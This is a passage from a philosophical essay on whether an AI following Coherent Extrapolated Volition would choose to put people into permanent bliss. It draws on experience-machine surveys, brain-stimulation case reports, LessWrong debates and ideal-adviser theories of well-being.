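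Weijers tested the idea on American adults recruited online. He described a machine that would permanently give one person a life vastly more enjoyable than an ordinary one, with enhanced versions of all their favourite people. He told participants to assume that the machine always worked perfectly, to ignore the effects on anyone else, and to say what was best for themselves. Of 140 people, 42% said they should accept. Another version added that all their family and friends had already accepted machines of their own and would be out of contact whether or not the participant accepted. Of the 101 people who read it, 68% said they should accept.

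The added detail doesn't change how pleasant or unreal the machine is, so much of the resistance to the original version must come from not wanting to lose particular people. This weakens arguments that rely on the refusal, because an AI that put people into machines would presumably do it to everybody, and then nobody would have family left outside.

### Choosing for a stranger

Asking people whether they would leave the machine doesn't remove status quo bias, because the machine is then the status quo. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried to design a question that favoured neither side. He gave each of his first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios. In Nozick's original scenario, 66 of 79 students (84%) refused to plug in, which is about what Nozick expected.

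When Weijers read people's reasons for refusing the machine, about a third of the refusers seemed to be rejecting the terms of the thought experiment, for instance by worrying that the machine would not work. He classed another 10% as having overactive imaginations because they added details that were not in the story or called the machine scary or unnatural. Buscicchi objects in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Nozick's main complaints about the machine include its artificiality, so a student who calls it unnatural may have understood the thought experiment very well.

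In Weijers's improved scenario, a stranger called Boris learns that he has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences. He must now choose whether to spend the rest of his life in the machine or in reality, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers asked participants what would be the best thing for Boris to do for himself, ignoring the effects on other people. This time 55% chose the machine.

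The 55% majority was 42 of 77 students, too close to an even split to mean much. Weijers concluded that the scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism. The rise from 16% to 55% is more interesting than the majority. In his 2018 summary of these experiments, Weijers attributes about 16 points of the rise to removing irrelevant worries, 12 to choosing for someone else, and 12 to splitting Boris's past evenly between the two lives, which is the only one of the three changes that isolates status quo bias.

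He had people choose for Boris instead of themselves because he thought people decide more rationally when they are detached. That may be so, but detachment also removes commitments that are not errors. Someone can sensibly advise a stranger to take a well-paid job that they would never take themselves. CEV is based on what people want, including what they want for their own lives, so there is no obvious reason for it to favor the advice they give Boris over the choices they make for themselves.

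Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, also asked about Boris but made the two lives equally happy. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose the real life for him. Rowland takes this to show that people think reality is good for us in itself. Buscicchi replies that choosing reality gives up no happiness in this case, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it. The survey also didn't offer "it makes no difference" as an answer, although only one of the 73 wrote that they would have chosen it. The result seems to show that people give reality some weight, but it can't show how much.

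The result of CEV depends on how much people value reality compared with pleasure. Rowland suggests that many people hold a view he calls pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, on which reality is good in itself but enough pleasure outweighs it. This would explain why De Brigard's students were far more willing to leave the machine when told their real life was in Monaco than when told it was in prison. Someone with this view could reject hedonism and still accept the machine if it offered enough pleasure, and a superintelligence could offer a great deal.

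But a superintelligence could also make real life much better, so it would not have to offer anyone the choice that Weijers gave his students. People who value both pleasure and reality would want a future with plenty of each, and Rowland's survey suggests that nearly all of them would choose the real life if it were as happy as the simulated one. The question is harder if maximum pleasure is so far beyond anything possible in a real life that even a very good real life seems as bad by comparison as the prison in West Virginia.

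### The philosophers' answers

Philosophers may be better than most people at following the terms of a thought experiment. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, conducted by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 77% of the philosophers who were asked said they would not enter the experience machine, and 13% said they would.

Philosophers' answers deserve less extra trust than one might expect. Guido Löhr (2018) gave philosophers several versions of the machine and found their answers only slightly more consistent than other people's. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople had misread or embellished the scenario. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son," though Nozick had asked readers to set such concerns aside. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, philosophers also learn from their textbooks that one is supposed to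 refuse.

In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) restates his argument about bias, adds risk aversion as a further explanation for why people refuse the machine, and points to Second Life, a virtual world in which users find meaning and fulfilment. Second Life shows that people can value a simulated place, but it is weaker evidence about the machine because its users know where they are, can log off, and spend their time there with other real people.

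### A pill, and pleasure without a simulated life

All these surveys are about a simulated life, but an AI that maximized pleasure would have reason to simulate one only if that were the most efficient way to produce the feeling. Two studies are about something closer to what such an AI would do, and their results support opposite conclusions.

In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), 29% of people would accept the experience machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and 89% would take a pill that improved their general functioning. The experience pill resembles wireheading in that it changes how people feel but not what they perceive. Since a slight majority would take it, many people evidently don't mind pleasure that comes from acting directly on the brain.

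However, they may mind what they would lose in permanent bliss. A person who has taken the pill still has a job, a family and a view of the real world, but gives up what Buscicchi calls affective appropriateness, meaning feelings that suit the situation, such as grief at a funeral. Someone in permanent bliss would give up almost everything else as well. The popularity of the functioning pill also suggests that people are happy to have their brains altered when this helps them do more.

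Inglis (2021), in *The Universal Pure Pleasure Machine*, asked about a scenario much closer than the experience machine to what a pleasure maximizer would produce. In it, every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant high like heroin, with no simulated world. She asked participants at a Chinese university, "is this a good future that we should desire to achieve?", and only 5.3% said yes.

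By comparison, 68% would accept Weijers's machine once their families had gone into machines of their own. In both cases everyone the participant loves is in a machine, but Weijers offered a rich imitation of life and asked what was best for the participant, while Inglis offered bare pleasure and asked what was good for the world. The studies differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most, but the gap is so large that the lack of an imitated life probably explains some of it. People who would accept a convincing imitation of friendship may not want a future with no friendship, real or imitated.

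Inglis's result is the best support for the claim that people now reject permanent bliss, but it comes from only one study. Buscicchi suspects that asking about everyone at once invites moral judgments, and that some participants may have found the bliss disgusting or imagined it as boring, contrary to the description. Hedonists asking what is good for one person should try to screen out moral judgments, but they are not a problem here because CEV works from everything people want, including what they want for others and for the world. The worry about boredom is more serious, because a person who knew more would not imagine the bliss as boring.

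Surveys can go no further than this, because they record quick answers to a short piece of fiction from people as they are now. Smith thinks the whole approach fails because nobody filling in a questionnaire is in the state of mind of someone facing the real choice. Buscicchi replies that a calm answer is likely to be more rational than one given under strong emotion. He seems right where extrapolation is concerned, since a person's volition should be closer to what they think when calm than to what they would say when facing the real machine. But a calm survey answer may still differ greatly from the one they would give if they knew all the facts and had years to think.

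### Which objections would survive more knowledge

Distrust of the machine is the easiest objection to deal with. Someone who fears power cuts or sadistic operators would stop fearing them if they knew that the machine was safe, so extrapolation should remove this objection and make them more willing to plug in. Most people would probably still refuse. Weijers told his online participants to assume that the machines always worked perfectly, and 58% still refused. Bramble asks whether plugging in seems best for someone whose machine in fact never fails, and he thinks most people still say no.

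Refusing the machine out of duty to others is not a mistake, and extrapolation should preserve such duties. A parent who knew more and thought longer would presumably still care what happened to their children. But if everyone were in bliss and hedonism were true, these duties would no longer be a reason to refuse, because nobody outside would need help. Buscicchi notes that even a committed utilitarian hedonist should refuse Nozick's offer while other people are still outside, since the hedonist could stay out and persuade two or more of them to plug in. A survey would count this person as refusing, though they would vote for putting everyone in machines. Present refusals therefore overstate opposition to universal bliss by an unknown amount.

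Fear and disgust are harder to classify. Bramble compares the fear of wires in one's skull to the fear of a spider that one knows has no venom, which suggests that knowing more is not always enough to remove a fear. CEV could also leave out squeamishness that people wish they didn't have, as it could leave out Fred's hatred. More of them would then presumably accept the machine. People's greater willingness to take the pill fits this, though the pill also leaves their contact with the world intact. But a person might endorse their disgust at universal bliss because they think it responds to something truly bad, and then there would be no reason for extrapolation to discard it.

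Knowing more would not directly cure status quo bias, because the bias is not ignorance of a fact. Someone who thought for longer might notice that they would refuse to enter a machine and also refuse to leave one, and decide that at least one of these answers had to change. That could move them towards the machine, or away from it if they decided that they ought to leave after all. They might instead conclude that both answers were right, because they love the people and projects they already have and would love different ones if they had lived differently. Psychologists call a preference for the status quo a bias only when it is inappropriate, so the extrapolated person would also have to decide whether it is inappropriate to prefer one's own life to a better one.

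Most of these corrections would make people more willing to enter the machine, which counts against the claim that refusing it is sound. But people also make errors that lead them to accept it. In Weijers's 2018 survey, those who had felt more depressed in the past week were more likely to choose the machine. He tested many variables without correcting for their number, so this may be chance, though a real link would not be surprising. If people would want to be rid of their depression, extrapolation might leave them less interested in escaping from their lives.

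### Silverstein's argument

Extrapolation might remove people's distrust, squeamishness and bias, and they might still say that they want a real life. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) offers a way to explain even this in terms of happiness. Silverstein agrees that most people would refuse the machine and that they want things other than happiness for their own sake, but he denies that this counts against hedonism as a theory of what is good for a person.

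He first argues that wanting something, even for its own sake, does not make it good for you. Imagine that tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that makes nearly everyone crave them intensely. People don't enjoy smoking, but they neglect the rest of their lives for it and refuse an offered cure because they no longer care about anything else. Almost everyone in this world wants to smoke for its own sake, yet smoking is plainly not good for them.

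The example is a good objection to inferring what is good for people directly from what they want. It also raises a problem for CEV. CEV can ignore the craving of Bostrom's alcoholic because he wishes he didn't have it, but Silverstein's smokers have no such wish. Unless more knowledge or thought gave them one, CEV would let them smoke. By the same reasoning, it would respect a stable refusal of bliss even if bliss were better for people. That would protect those who refuse, but it would also keep CEV from making them as well off as possible.

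Silverstein, drawing on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, explains the refusal as a result of conditioning, which strengthens desires that lead to happiness and weakens those that lead to misery. A student may take up philosophy because it is fun and end up wanting to do it for its own sake. Conditioning tends not to strengthen the desire for happiness itself, because people who aim only at their own happiness tend not to get it, which Henry Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism. Being deceived nearly always ends in suffering, so people learn to want contact with reality more than they want happiness.

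In ordinary life, wanting to stay in touch with reality and pursuing things other than happiness serve people well. The experience machine is one of the very few situations in which losing touch with reality does not hurt and pursuing happiness directly works. People recoil from it because they learned their desires in ordinary life, where neither is usually true. Silverstein goes further and says that if all desires trace back to happiness, the best explanation is that only happiness is good for its own sake.

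Buscicchi replies that Silverstein's argument depends on psychological hedonism, the claim that people are motivated only by pleasure, and that people's refusal of the machine is a counterexample to that claim. This reply misses the more careful version of Silverstein's argument. He accepts that people come to want things other than pleasure, and he needs only that happiness explains much of how they came to want them.

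There is better evidence against the stronger version. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* describes an experiment on rats that had never been short of salt, and so had never found very strong salt pleasant. The first time researchers depleted their salt, the rats' brains showed signs of wanting intense doses. So at least one desire can arise without past pleasure to condition it. An appetite for salt is very different from a wish to live in the real world, but the experiment makes it harder to claim that every desire can be traced back to happiness.

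Bramble also asks Silverstein how conditioning could lead me to judge that contact with reality is good for a stranger, even if it explains why I want that contact for myself. He finds it obvious that plugging in would not be best for someone, but doubts that he has any intrinsic desire for reality that could be distorting his view. He then asks which judgments about well-being would be left if we threw out all those that our desires have shaped. This last question seems the most damaging, because it also applies to judgments about pleasure. Roger Crisp, himself sympathetic to hedonism, suggests that early humans who valued honesty and achievement had more surviving children. Evolution presumably made people like pleasure for much the same reason. If such an origin discredits the wish for a real life, it should discredit the wish for pleasure too.

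What CEV would do here depends mainly on whether people would stop wanting reality once they learned how they came to want it. Silverstein's own account suggests many would not. He says he would go on studying philosophy even if it no longer made him happy, at least until repeated bad experiences wore the desire away, and reading a theory about conditioning is not that kind of experience. Similarly, learning that he first fell for his wife because she laughed at his jokes does not usually make a man love her less.

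Silverstein also thinks it is good that people want to stay in touch with reality, because this desire makes them happier in the world as it is. That justification would no longer hold if a superintelligence could supply endless bliss. People who already believed that only happiness matters would then have a reason to give up the desire, but others could accept Silverstein's whole account of its origin and still want to keep it.

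## What knowing how bliss feels would do to the refusal

Hardly anyone who refuses permanent bliss knows what it feels like. They could learn everything about the machine's safety and the origins of their own desires and still not know how bliss feels. CEV is based on what people would want if they "knew more", and knowing how something feels seems to be a kind of knowledge. An extrapolated self who had that knowledge might drop the refusal as readily as Fred drops his request for box A.

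### Two ice creams

In January 2010, Wei Dai and another LessWrong contributor argued about this possibility. Wei Dai had suggested that a friendly AI, meaning one built to serve human interests, would try to work out what you would prefer if you knew how wireheading felt, and might then tell you that you would choose it. Wei Dai meant only that people who have never tried wireheading shouldn't be so sure they prefer to go without it, and was not proposing to wirehead anyone by force.

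Kaj Sotala (2010), in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, answered that you can be wrong about whether you will like something, but not about whether you want it. Sotala argued that when people try something and then want it, the experience has changed their brains rather than revealed an earlier mistake, and that with the right technology someone could make anybody want anything.

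Sotala's example is "anti-wireheading". Suppose surgeons rewire someone to feel excruciating pain and to compulsively try to get it back if it ever stops. Nobody would conclude from this person's new desire for pain that they were mistaken not to want it before, or that the operation was all right. Likewise, a wirehead's approval of wireheading doesn't show that an earlier refusal was mistaken or that wireheading them was all right.

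That is a good answer to anyone who justifies wireheading by pointing out how much wireheads want to continue. But Wei Dai had not argued this, and Sotala added a correction to the post. Wei Dai would consult someone who knows how the state feels but whose motives nobody has rewired. That person would obviously refuse anti-wireheading, but it is much less obvious that they would refuse bliss.

Commenters also attacked the title. One described a person who refuses to try sushi, gives in to a friend, loves it and then eats it all the time. It seems natural to say that this person was wrong about sushi. The commenter compared this with a committed vegetarian who is forced to eat beef and likes it so much that he can't stop, although eating it distresses him. The vegetarian was not wrong to avoid beef. The commenter thought the cases differ because only the vegetarian has something other than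 pleasure at stake.

Another commenter looked instead at expectations: someone who avoids sushi wrongly expects it to taste horrible, while someone who refuses wireheading correctly expects to enjoy it immensely. This explanation is more useful for CEV because it identifies a specific error for extrapolation to correct. It also implies that people who refuse bliss are not making that error.

People who refuse wireheading could still be wrong about how good it would be. Wei Dai asked Sotala to imagine choosing between a red ice cream and a blue one. You have tasted neither, and you pick the red one because you like red. An AI predicts that you would choose the blue one if you knew how they tasted. Sotala agreed to switch, since the aim was to eat the nicest ice cream. But someone who wanted the nicest ice cream *as long as it wasn't blue* would not switch, and Sotala thought the same was true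 of people who want the best possible life as long as it doesn't involve wireheading.

Wei Dai replied that people can know bliss would be the best possible feeling without knowing how good that feeling would be. Sotala conceded that learning this might sway a few people, and that an AI could then make them switch just by telling them. By the end of the exchange, the two mostly disagreed about how many people would change their minds, and neither had much evidence.

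### Eight ways for wants to change

During the exchange, Wei Dai posted a list of eight ways a person's wants can change, mostly borrowed from another commenter. Wei Dai considered three acceptable: settling a question of logic, taking account of new evidence, and correcting a past error in reasoning. Two were unacceptable: making a new error, and unintended physical changes such as brain damage. Wei Dai thought the acceptability of the other three would depend on the case: forgetting information, deliberately modifying the brain, and "other".

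Wei Dai classed feeling bliss as new evidence. Sotala distinguished between knowing abstractly that bliss would be wonderful, which people already do, and knowing how it feels, in the sense of knowing what it is like to be a bat. Knowledge of how a state feels is difficult to give to someone who is not in it. For example, remembering a happy day does not make you as happy as you were then. You might feel a little of that happiness, long to have it back, feel bitter that you can't, or feel nothing much.

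Sotala argued that if an AI gave an extrapolated self a bare memory of bliss, the memory would only present old information in a new format and should change no preferences. If the AI attached a strong longing to the memory, preferences would change, but the AI would then have altered the person's motives directly.

This seems right about the two extremes, but a real experience of great pleasure would probably both show people that bliss is better than they had supposed, which is evidence, and train them to seek it, which is closer to a physical modification. An AI that looked only at their final answer could not tell whether the evidence or the training had produced it. To find out, it would need to know how pleasure and motivation are connected in the brain.

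### Wanting and liking

In a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, rats repeatedly pressed a lever to receive electrical brain stimulation. Researchers came to speak of "pleasure centers". *Brain stimulation and reward* (1979), a review article, describes how animals, including humans, will stimulate their own brains, sometimes to exhaustion. If the rats were overwhelmed by pleasure, their behaviour suggests that anyone who felt bliss would choose it over everything else.

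The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have since given reasons to doubt that. They separate *wanting*, the motivation to pursue a reward, from *liking*, the pleasure of having it. *Are wireheads happy?* (2010), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes one of the experiments behind this distinction. Researchers at the University of Michigan gave rats a favourite food and used lip-licking as a sign of liking. When they knocked out the liking system, the rats ate just as much but stopped licking their lips. When they knocked out the wanting system, the rats seemed to enjoy the food just as much once they had it, but made little effort to get it.

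Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, report that a large, distributed system generates wanting, while liking comes from a small set of "hotspots". They add that some of the best-known pleasure electrodes may not have produced pleasure. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Berridge calls the liking circuit fragile and suggests this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

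So a rat that presses a lever until it collapses may crave something it barely enjoys. Alexander has felt a mild version of this with Pringles. He seldom wants any, but after eating one he wants another much more strongly, though they taste no better than before. He had the opposite experience with a novel he was writing. He loved every second he spent on it, but never got past the second chapter because he could not make himself sit down and start.

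If wanting and liking can be this separate, the rats' behavior is weak evidence of what a person who had felt pure pleasure would choose. Sotala even claims that someone could enjoy every minute of wireheading and want it to stop. Whether that is possible depends partly on what pleasure is. The philosopher David Sobel discusses several accounts in *Varieties of Hedonism* (2002). On one, pleasure is a sensation, like a tickle, that people may or may not want. On another, which Sobel takes from Richard Brandt, pleasure is whatever in an experience makes you want it to continue for its own sake. If Brandt is right, people in maximum bliss must strongly want it to go on, though they might want other things more.

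The experiments on rats do not decide between these accounts. A rat that won't cross its cage for food may still want the taste to last while the food is in its mouth. The experiments also offer no protection against a superintelligence, which would presumably know where the hotspots are and could turn up liking, wanting or both. They do show that an AI modelling a person in bliss can choose whether to turn up wanting along with liking. If it does, the modelled person's approval is as worthless as that of Sotala's anti-wirehead.

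Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson also distinguish two kinds of wanting. They put the word in quotation marks when they mean an urge that reward cues trigger through the brain's dopamine systems. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that without quotation marks the word has its ordinary meaning, a conscious desire with a goal the person could state. CEV should presumably follow the ordinary kind. The two can conflict, as when someone has a strong urge for another dose but a considered desire never to touch the drug again.

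### Patients who controlled the current

A few human cases are more informative than many rats because people can say whether they approve of what they are doing. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, the psychiatrist Robert Heath of Tulane University began implanting electrodes in the 1950s in patients institutionalized with epilepsy, schizophrenia, depression and other severe conditions. His *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two patients who could stimulate their own brains, and concludes that patients will stimulate some regions frequently for reasons other than pleasure. So in people too, how often someone presses a button is a poor measure of how much they enjoy the stimulation, and a worse measure of whether they endorse it.

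*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes the most alarming case. Surgeons had placed an electrode in a 48-year-old woman's thalamus to relieve chronic pain and given her a device to control the current. She found the stimulation erotic, especially near full power. She spent whole days using the device and neglected her family and her hygiene. She tampered with it to get a stronger current and developed an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial.

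Judged only by her behaviour, she preferred the electrode to everything else in her life. But according to the case report, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she sometimes begged for help limiting her access to the device, then demanded it back after a short break. Like Bostrom's alcoholic, she had a craving and also a wish to be free of it. Two parts of CEV would favour the wish: the clause about being more the people we wished we were, and Arbital's condition that people have better self-control than they do now.

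Her case is weaker evidence about permanent bliss, because the stimulation also made her miserable. The report links her compulsive use to attacks of anxiety, a feeling of detachment from herself and almost complete inactivity. A wirehead who felt only pleasure would have fewer reasons than she did to ask for help, and perhaps none.

A 33-year-old man with electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, asked for more current when he was calm. He had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. "How Happy Is Too Happy?", a 2012 paper by the German neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues, describes his case, and the science writer Lone Frank retells it in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*. Synofzik was adjusting the stimulator after a battery change, and at each voltage the man rated his happiness and his anxiety out of 10.

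At 1 volt the man's happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 2 volts the scores were 3 and 6. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10, his anxiety vanished, and he said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which put both scores at a roughly normal level. The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn it up because he felt he needed to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. The man accepted this, came to checkups for a short time, and then disappeared.

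He made his request at 3 volts, when he felt fine and had a day-old memory of how 4 volts felt, so it does not look like compulsion. This is the closest real case to what Wei Dai had in mind, in which someone who has felt intense pleasure returns to an ordinary state and then says what they want. He wanted more than his doctor would give him, which should worry anyone who relies on people to keep refusing bliss after they have felt it.

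But he asked only to be somewhat happier for a few weeks while he got on with his life, and he had already found 5 volts too much. He may also have mainly wanted relief from anxiety. Sotala would probably sympathize with him. In the 2010 discussion, Sotala objected to wireheading mainly because it meant simply existing and doing nothing else. Sotala would have objected much less to being close to maximally happy nearly all the time while still being motivated to do things.

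Doctors who use these electrodes disagree about what stronger stimulation would do. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who pioneered brain stimulation for depression, told Frank that stimulating the reward system will produce people who demand more and more current. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who does stimulate part of that system in depressed patients, said he had never seen even mild mania in them. When he turned the current up too high, the worst they felt was a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. None of these patients has felt anything like the bliss that a superintelligence could produce, so their reactions are weak evidence of what an extrapolated self would say about it.

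### Judges who have tried both

In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed judging which of two pleasures is worth more by asking people who know both, and going with the majority if they disagree. He considered one pleasure higher in quality if those people would not give it up for any amount of the other, even though keeping it brings more discontent. Mill thought the pleasures of the intellect would pass this test against those of the body.

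Mill's test relies on the judgment of people who have tried both lives, and people who refuse bliss have tried only one. Anybody an AI had wireheaded in middle age would have tried both. Mill would probably say that wireheads are no longer competent judges, since he believed that people who settle for lower pleasures have often lost the capacity for higher ones. A competent judge would then have to be someone who had experienced bliss and come out with all their capacities intact. Nobody like this exists, but an AI could model one.

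People who had known both bliss and ordinary life might still not rank one above the other. Sobel quotes an objection from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who would not give up the pleasure of reading fiction for any amount of chocolate, or chocolate for any amount of fiction. By Mill's test, each pleasure would be higher than the other. If people felt the same way about bliss and ordinary life, they would want a future with some of each, and an AI that followed their wishes would not maximize pleasure.

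Ideal adviser theories develop Mill's idea into the claim that what is good for you is what a fully informed and rational version of you would want for you. Muehlhauser and Williamson, who apply these theories to CEV in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), explain why this differs from what that version of you would want for itself. If you want to see a film, you should look up when it starts, but your fully informed self has no desire to look it up because they already know. So Peter Railton asked what you would want yourself to want if you viewed your present situation "fully and vividly informed" and free of errors in reasoning. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, calls this the advice model.

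The advice model gives some protection against craving. A former heroin user who still longs for the drug may urge a friend never to try it, and an adviser who has felt bliss and craves more could likewise advise their ordinary self to keep away. The protection fails if the adviser endorses the craving, because someone who has come to believe that nothing else in life compares with bliss will want it for their ordinary self too.

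In a 1995 article, the philosopher Connie Rosati asked why an ordinary person should listen to an idealized version of themselves. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good", explains that an adviser may need emotional capacities the person lacks in order to understand all the options. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them loves it obsessively. The philosopher Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* similarly holds that the goals we use to judge a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own goals. If an extrapolated self wanted bliss only because the AI had given it an appetite the original person never had, Rosati and Noggle could both say that it no longer spoke for that person.

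### Whether one mind can compare the lives

Several philosophers have argued that no adviser could be fully informed in the way these theories require. In 1988 David Velleman objected that the same fact can be presented in many ways, such as in words or pictures, and that people's motives depend on the presentation as well as the fact. "Fully informed" therefore does not describe a single state of mind. This seems especially true of bliss, which an AI could present as a graph, a memory or the experience itself.

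Sobel's objections, from 1994, start from the claim that you can judge some lives only by living them. If the adviser lives them one after another, the earlier lives will affect how the adviser experiences the later ones. Somebody who has spent forty years in bliss, for example, cannot then experience an ordinary childhood as an ordinary child does. Sobel therefore considers an adviser who gets amnesia after each life and recovers all the memories at the end. But suddenly recalling a life is different from living it, and the adviser may no longer be able to appreciate what each life was like from the inside. The process might also drive the adviser mad.

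Rosati reached a similar conclusion. Someone who tries licorice ice cream and then peach can compare them because their tastes stay the same throughout. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of obtuseness is different, because each life develops some sensibilities and destroys others. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that they had no personality left on which to base a preference.

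Wei Dai's analogy of two ice creams looks less helpful here, because it fits bliss only if someone could experience bliss without changing how they judge it. That is plausible for a short, mild dose, and Synofzik's patient seems to have managed it. But years of the most intense pleasure physically possible may leave someone with little in common with the person they were before.

Norlin points out that Rosati does not prove that an ideal adviser is impossible. Her arguments leave open a more modest theory, in which the adviser knows only as much as the person being advised is capable of knowing. In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern Branwen reconstructs Sobel's argument and finds that it depends on the premise that the method must never make a mistake. Gwern rejects this premise because every method for judging lives would make some mistakes. Gwern also cites a thesis by Stephen Campbell,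 who replies that a ranking can be accurate without being perfectly precise, as when people compare flavours of ice cream.

Muehlhauser and Williamson make the same kind of reply for CEV. Railton's theory is supposed to define what is good for a person, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case. CEV is only supposed to help an AI find out what people value, accurately enough to create what Yudkowsky calls a nice place to live. This is a reasonable defence against small errors, but it does not help much if the adviser would firmly reject permanent bliss when informed in one way and firmly accept it when informed in another.

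Muehlhauser and Williamson also suggest replacing the single overburdened mind with a parliament. In this model, inspired by Bostrom, the AI simulates many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and appoints some of them to vote and trade. No member needs amnesia or has to live every life. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that no member could compare all the possible lives, and that the AI would have to choose the members carefully. If most versions had gone mad, for example, a random selection would fill most of the parliament with mad members.

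The same would happen with bliss. It would probably win if the AI filled most of the seats with versions who had spent decades in bliss, and lose if most had only read about it. The parliament is a sensible way to combine conflicting answers once the AI has appointed the members, but how much each member should have felt is still an open question.

### A description, a memory or the experience itself

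An AI could inform an extrapolated self about bliss by giving it a description, a memory or the experience itself. Each would probably lead to a different verdict. Wei Dai and Sotala came close to distinguishing all three.

An extrapolated self given a description of bliss learns every fact about it that can be put into words and figures, including how intense it is, what it would replace, and how firmly people in that state would refuse to leave. Most people would probably still say no. Yudkowsky accepted that Stock's pills might be far more fun than science and still turned them down. In Inglis's survey, only about one person in twenty wanted the future of pure pleasure, though the scenario made clear how good it would feel. Sotala conceded that a few people would change their minds if they learned how good "best" is.

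People can also react to the same description in opposite ways. One commenter on Alexander's post had read that long walks and peaceful hobbies make people happier than demanding careers and children do, but decided to pursue what they wanted anyway. Another, who had read thousands of pages of the same research and rearranged their life around it, was amazed that two people with the same information had chosen so differently.

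Gwern quotes the philosopher Anton Tupa, who doubts that knowing how an experience feels tells anyone much about its value. Tupa's view would help opponents of bliss, but it seems too strong. Most people would trust a friend who had lived through a serious illness to judge how bad it was more than a friend who had only read about it. If the same is true of pleasure, an adviser who has only a description of bliss might undervalue it without realizing.

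The verdict is hardest to predict when the extrapolated self is back in an ordinary state and remembers having been in bliss. If the memory carries no feeling, and Sotala is right that such a memory is just another description, most people would go on refusing. But a natural memory of the best experience of your life would carry a lot of feeling, and would probably make people more favourable to maximizing pleasure. The slender evidence from Synofzik's patient suggests they might ask for more pleasure in their lives but stop well short of giving up everything else.

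The AI would still have to decide how much longing to include. It might include as much as the person would naturally have felt after coming out of bliss. But part of that longing would come from the wanting system, like Alexander's sudden need for a second Pringle, and there is no obvious reason to count that part.

If the AI gives the extrapolated self the live experience and asks the question during it, that self will almost certainly say yes. On Brandt's account of pleasure, this is close to true by definition. Even if pleasure is only a sensation, stopping would look like a terrible loss. Sobel worried that an adviser used to perfection might decide that their ordinary self would be better off dead, just as people might think they would be better off dead after severe brain damage. One commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* found this confused, because the obvious advice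 would be to raise the ordinary person to the adviser's level. That is reassuring if the adviser is wiser than we are, but if the adviser is in electrode bliss, it means wireheading everyone.

Yudkowsky replied to this worry of Sobel's in a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post. He traced it to a known inconsistency in how people judge gains and losses. They typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, so an adviser who starts in the best state sees anything worse as a disaster. He would have the AI convert such reactions into a consistent ranking of outcomes that doesn't depend on where the adviser starts. This would remove the unfair advantage that bliss gets from being the adviser's current state, but not any advantage it has because it feels so good.

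Someone might try to introduce people to bliss more fairly, in small steps. A commenter on Sotala's post argued that people would welcome most small improvements to their minds, then the next ones, until they were just short of total wireheading and clearly saw it as the right choice. The commenter therefore thought that refusing bliss at the start was neurotic and that an AI would be right to fix it. But each step changes the person who then approves the next one. Someone who can see from the start where the steps lead has no less reason to object than if the AI proposed to take them there all at once.

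### Why the formula does not choose

"Knew more" fits all three methods. A person who gains a memory knows more than before, and so, in a sense, does a person having a new experience. Arbital's version, in which people know everything the AI knows, sounds more exact, but an AI might know every fact about human pleasure without ever having felt any. People who knew only what that AI knows would have only a description. If the AI's knowledge includes detailed models of people in bliss, it is unclear whether sharing that knowledge means sharing the feeling. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists access to all relevant information and vivid imaginative acquaintance with the facts as separate ways to idealize a person, but CEV's wording does not distinguish between them.

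The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets people decide how the AI should inform them, but it needs a starting point, and the answer can depend on whether the AI asks people as they are now or people who have already felt bliss. Many people today would presumably refuse to let the AI put their extrapolated selves into a state that guarantees a particular answer, though they might accept a description of bliss, or a memory of it with most of the craving removed. People who have already felt bliss may see nothing wrong with having their extrapolated selves feel it directly.

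Picking whichever life people would be glad of afterwards doesn't help either. Krister Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't. This person's preferences depend on the choice, so they give no stable standard for making it. Bliss reverses the pattern, since ordinary people would mostly prefer ordinary life and wireheads would prefer wireheading, but the difficulty is the same.

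In the same 2013 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that if he were addicted to heroin he would think heroin was a great idea, and that he did not want this to count as a reason to give him any. He leaned toward having the AI work out how his *current* values judge possible future experiences, including the experience of having new desires satisfied. The AI would know how strongly a future self would feel without adopting those feelings as its own. This is close to adding a description, and would make the refusal of bliss much more likely to survive.

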